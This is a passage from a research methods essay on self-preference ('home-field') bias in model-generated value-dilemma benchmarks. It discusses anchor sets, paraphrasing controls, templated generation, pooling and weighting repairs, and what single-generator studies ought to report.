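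The noise on value dilemmas could be higher or lower. In Żatuchin's three datasets, the estimate ranged from zero for research papers to 0.059 for films. With zero noise, the simple calculation holds. A pilot study could estimate the noise by running some pairs several times, since part of the film noise came from unstable answers. In three runs, GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's film summaries over human ones 54%, 66% and 70% of the time, while its invalid answers rose from 22 to 94 to 142. Researchers should therefore record invalid answers and the option order for each question.

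### Finding out which family gains

Researchers can't tell from a positive γ alone whose score to correct. In the worked example with two families, A's model led by 0.08 on A's items and B's model led by 0.02 on B's. An anchor set of items written by people or an unrelated source gives a third comparison. If A's model leads by 0.03 on the anchor set, each family's items shifted the comparison by 0.05 in favour of its own model. If B's model leads by 0.02 there, as it did on B's items, only A's items are unusual.

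Even then, A's model may have done especially well on A's items, or B's model especially badly. A model from a third family, C, can help tell which happened. If A's model gains on C's model between the anchor set and A's items, while the gap between B's and C's models stays the same, then A's model has an advantage. If the gap between A's and C's models stays the same and B's model falls behind both, then B's model has trouble with A's items.

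All this assumes that the models' leads would be the same on both sets if authorship had no effect. The AIRiskDilemmas comparison did not meet this assumption because its two sets of questions had different formats. A good anchor set matches the generators' dilemmas in topic, length and type of question.

*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) contains 345 human-written dilemmas that could serve as an anchor set. They come from public websites and cover medicine, business, journalism and government. In one, a bank employee enters a $100 cheque as $1,000 and pays out $900 too much. She will lose her job if her manager reports the loss, and the question is whether the bank may take the money back from the customer's account without asking the customer. These dilemmas are much longer than the three-sentence ones in AIRiskDilemmas, so having the generators write longer dilemmas in the same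 four fields would be easier than shortening the human-written ones.

Only the situations contain no model writing. GPT-4o drafted the proposed actions, the reasons for and against them, and the descriptions of characters with different values, and people then checked and edited the drafts. A study of home-field advantage should leave out the reasons and characters and have people write the actions from scratch. Lee and colleagues left out the characters when they measured each model's basic preference. Some respondents may also have read the dilemmas online, perhaps with an expert's discussion of what to do.

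The anchor set is also small. With 345 anchor dilemmas, 2,000 home items, and consistency again near 0.8, a comparison of two respondents has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 0.09. Confirming a gain of 0.05 would take a larger anchor set or comparison with several unrelated respondents.

### Separating wording from content

If γ is clearly positive, the next step is to find its cause. To test whether phrasing contributes, other model families can reword the dilemmas. The original generator should reword them too, as a control, because any rewrite may shorten a story or lose a loaded word such as "hide". If the home-field advantage is 0.05 in the original wording, 0.05 after the generator's own rewrite and 0.03 after another family's, phrasing accounts for about 0.02 of the advantage.

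Xu and colleagues warn that the paraphrasing model can introduce biases of its own. If B's model rewords all of A's dilemmas, B's respondents may benefit from the familiar wording, which would make A's advantage seem to depend more on phrasing than it does. Rotating the paraphrasing among several families avoids giving any one of them this benefit. The analysis can then include one same-family term for the family that wrote the dilemma and another for the family that reworded it.

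Rewording a dilemma keeps its facts, its stakes and much of its detail, so it should not remove an advantage that comes from shared concepts or priorities. Anthropic's advantage on the wine questions may be an example, since it remained after paraphrasing. Khudov attributes it to leftover style, but the questions' content could equally explain it. Giving every generator the same facts would help to separate the effects of style and content.

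Fixed templates control more of the content. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) describes OffTheRails, a test with 50 scenarios built from diagrams of cause and effect. Each scenario has eight versions, for 400 items in total. The versions vary whether the harm is a means to the good outcome or a side effect of it, whether it depends on the person's choice or would happen anyway, and whether the person causes it or fails to prevent it.

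In one scenario, an architect, Noor, can improve a park, but residents will lose the use of it for a while. In another version, they will lose it anyway because the city has ordered construction. In a third, a colleague is behind the renovation and Noor does nothing to stop it. If generators from several families filled in the same template, their dilemmas would share these variations, so a difference between families could not come from one family writing more dilemmas about unavoidable harm, for example.

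The template still leaves the generator a lot of freedom. GPT-4 chose the characters, actions, harms and benefits in OffTheRails, so its priorities could affect how much was at stake on each side. The researchers asked it to match mild harms with small benefits and severe harms with large benefits, and had 80 people rate the results for ten scenarios on a seven-point scale. Severe harms scored 1.42 points worse than mild ones, but large benefits scored only 0.69 points better than small ones. GPT-4's matching therefore didn't agree with the raters' judgments, and balancing the stakes would take human ratings of every dilemma.

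GPT-4 also could not reliably distinguish a means from a side effect when it wrote both versions of a dilemma together, so Fränken and colleagues had it write them separately. Other generators may make different mistakes, so someone has to check that each dilemma still fits its template.

Researchers can go further and supply all the facts, so that the generator only writes the story. The choice of situation can then no longer favour models from the generator's family, though phrasing, emphasis and the amount of detail still can. If the advantage is 0.05 when the generator invents the facts and close to zero when researchers supply them, most of it comes from the choice of situation. Comparing two estimates takes more data than measuring one, so this is worth doing only after the main test has found an advantage.

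### Repairs from tests with right answers

Yuan and colleagues designed Silencer to remove the self-bias they had measured. The generators first share their lists of topics and other question attributes, and each makes a combined list to write from. They then paraphrase one another's questions and correct their own answer keys after reading the other models' answers. Finally, the method merges the tests into one, weighting some generators more than others.

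Across three subjects and two ways of writing tests, Silencer cut average self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009. The average correlation with scores on human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The method used about 30% more tokens, the units of text that developers charge for. These are the results for one of the two ways of writing tests:

| Stage | Mathematics | Language understanding | Commonsense reasoning |
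|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 0.1205 | 0.0802 | 0.1102 |
| After shared topics, paraphrasing and corrected keys | 0.1002 | 0.0517 | 0.0934 |
| After simple pooling as well | 0.0218 | 0.0076 | 0.0178 |
| After weighting as well | 0.0140 | 0.0011 | 0.0053 |

Pooling made by far the largest difference, and most of its effect is probably dilution. If a model gains 0.10 on its own questions and nothing on the rest, it gains 0.033 on an equal mix from three generators and 0.014 on an equal mix from seven. In a separate comparison, Yuan and colleagues found that simple pooling left a self-bias of 0.031 with three generators and 0.008 with seven. Pooling does not make the questions themselves less biased. Lengthening the test did not reduce self-bias, which stayed at 0.021 after simple pooling when the researchers doubled and then quadrupled the number of questions.

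The weighting method starts by giving every generator equal weight and calculating each model's score on the combined test. It then gives more weight to generators whose own tests produce scores similar to the combined ones, recalculates the combined scores, and repeats this until the weights settle. With three generators, weighting reduced self-bias only from 0.031 to 0.030, because three tests are too few to show which one is unusual. With seven, it reduced self-bias from 0.008 to 0.005.

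### Which repairs suit value dilemmas

Value studies can use pooling without changes. They can also give all generators the same seeds and lists of values, so that no single family determines which conflicts the study covers. Paraphrasing is another option, although its benefit was uneven even on tests with right answers. In commonsense reasoning, self-bias was 0.1107 with paraphrasing and 0.1102 without it.

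Correcting the answer key has no direct equivalent for dilemmas, because they have no right answer. Models could revise their value tags or risk labels after seeing one another's, but agreement would not make the labels correct. Every family might label hiding the resident's fall as deception, while many people would call it respect for her privacy. A more informative approach is to calculate the value ranking separately with each family's tags and report how much it changes.

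Weighting generators by agreement could seriously distort a value study. Suppose two generators write mostly about honesty and privacy, and a third writes about loyalty. A model may answer less consistently about loyalty than about honesty, so the third set will give different scores even if it favours no model. If the three sets correlate with the combined scores at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the third generator's share falls from 33% to 14%, and the study loses most of its evidence about loyalty. It is safer to give the generators equal shares, fixed before anyone sees the answers.

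Xu and colleagues tried a different fix that requires neither right answers nor several generators. They kept the 50 of each model's 200 source texts that shared the fewest short character sequences with that model's other texts. They compared these with 50 random texts and the 50 most repetitive. An outside program graded the translations, and negative values again mean that a model ranked better on its own test.

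| Texts kept | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most repetitive | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 | −0.247 |
| Random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 | −0.167 |
| Most varied | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 | −0.107 |

Keeping the most varied texts reduced the average bias by about a third compared with random selection. When the models also graded the translations, the reduction was much smaller, from −0.405 to −0.372, and GPT-4.1's bias did not fall. Selecting texts this way changes the writing being graded, so it can do little about bias in the grading itself.

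The source texts were in Aymara and Bemba, and English dilemmas have less repetition to remove. The filter could also miss the most important similarity between dilemmas, because two stories can set the same duty against the same harm in different words. A filter for dilemmas should therefore compare plots and values as well as wording. Nobody seems to have tested whether such filtering reduces home-field advantage.

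### Rankings without home items

A study with several generators can also exclude items written by a model's own family from that model's score, as *DynamicMCPBench* does in a second ranking. This removes the home-field advantage, but models from different families are then scored on different items.

Excluding each model's home dilemmas can distort a ranking, because the models are then scored on sets of different difficulty. Suppose three equally good models, from families A, B and C, have no home-field advantage and all score 0.9 on A's dilemmas, 0.8 on B's and 0.7 on C's. Without home dilemmas, A's model averages 0.75, B's 0.80 and C's 0.85, so the model whose family wrote the hardest dilemmas comes first. Researchers can avoid this by comparing two models only on dilemmas that neither family wrote. To rank all the models at once, they can fit the equation with the same-family term and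 compare the respondent effects, which adjust for how easy each set is.

Limiting each generator's share of the questions is simpler and reduces the advantage. Khudov let no generator write more than 21% of the wine questions, and Claude wrote 19%. At that share, a home gap of 9 to 10 points adds nearly 2 points to the overall score of Anthropic's models. The leading models were within about 3 points of each other, so even this smaller advantage could have changed their order.

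### What a study with one generator should report

Many studies will still use a single generator, so they cannot estimate a home-field advantage. They should report this limitation, name the exact models that wrote, tagged and judged the dilemmas, and identify which respondents are related to those models. Results that involve only unrelated respondents need no correction for this problem. The tables should also include related respondents, with a mark beside their names.

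The study can state how large an advantage would overturn each main conclusion about a related model. In *Right vs. Right*, an advantage of about 10 points on the Claude-written dilemmas would have overturned Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead.

Adding a second generator takes little extra work if the seeds and prompts already exist, but with a small second set of dilemmas a study can detect only a large effect. By the simple calculation, a study with 200 dilemmas from each of two families has an 80% chance of detecting a double difference of about 0.16. If a study this small finds no effect, it should report the confidence interval and not conclude that there is no advantage.

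Publishing the seeds, prompts, dilemmas and individual answers lets other researchers add generators the study left out. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues posted their stress-testing data on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. Every published dilemma should be labeled with the name of the model that wrote it.
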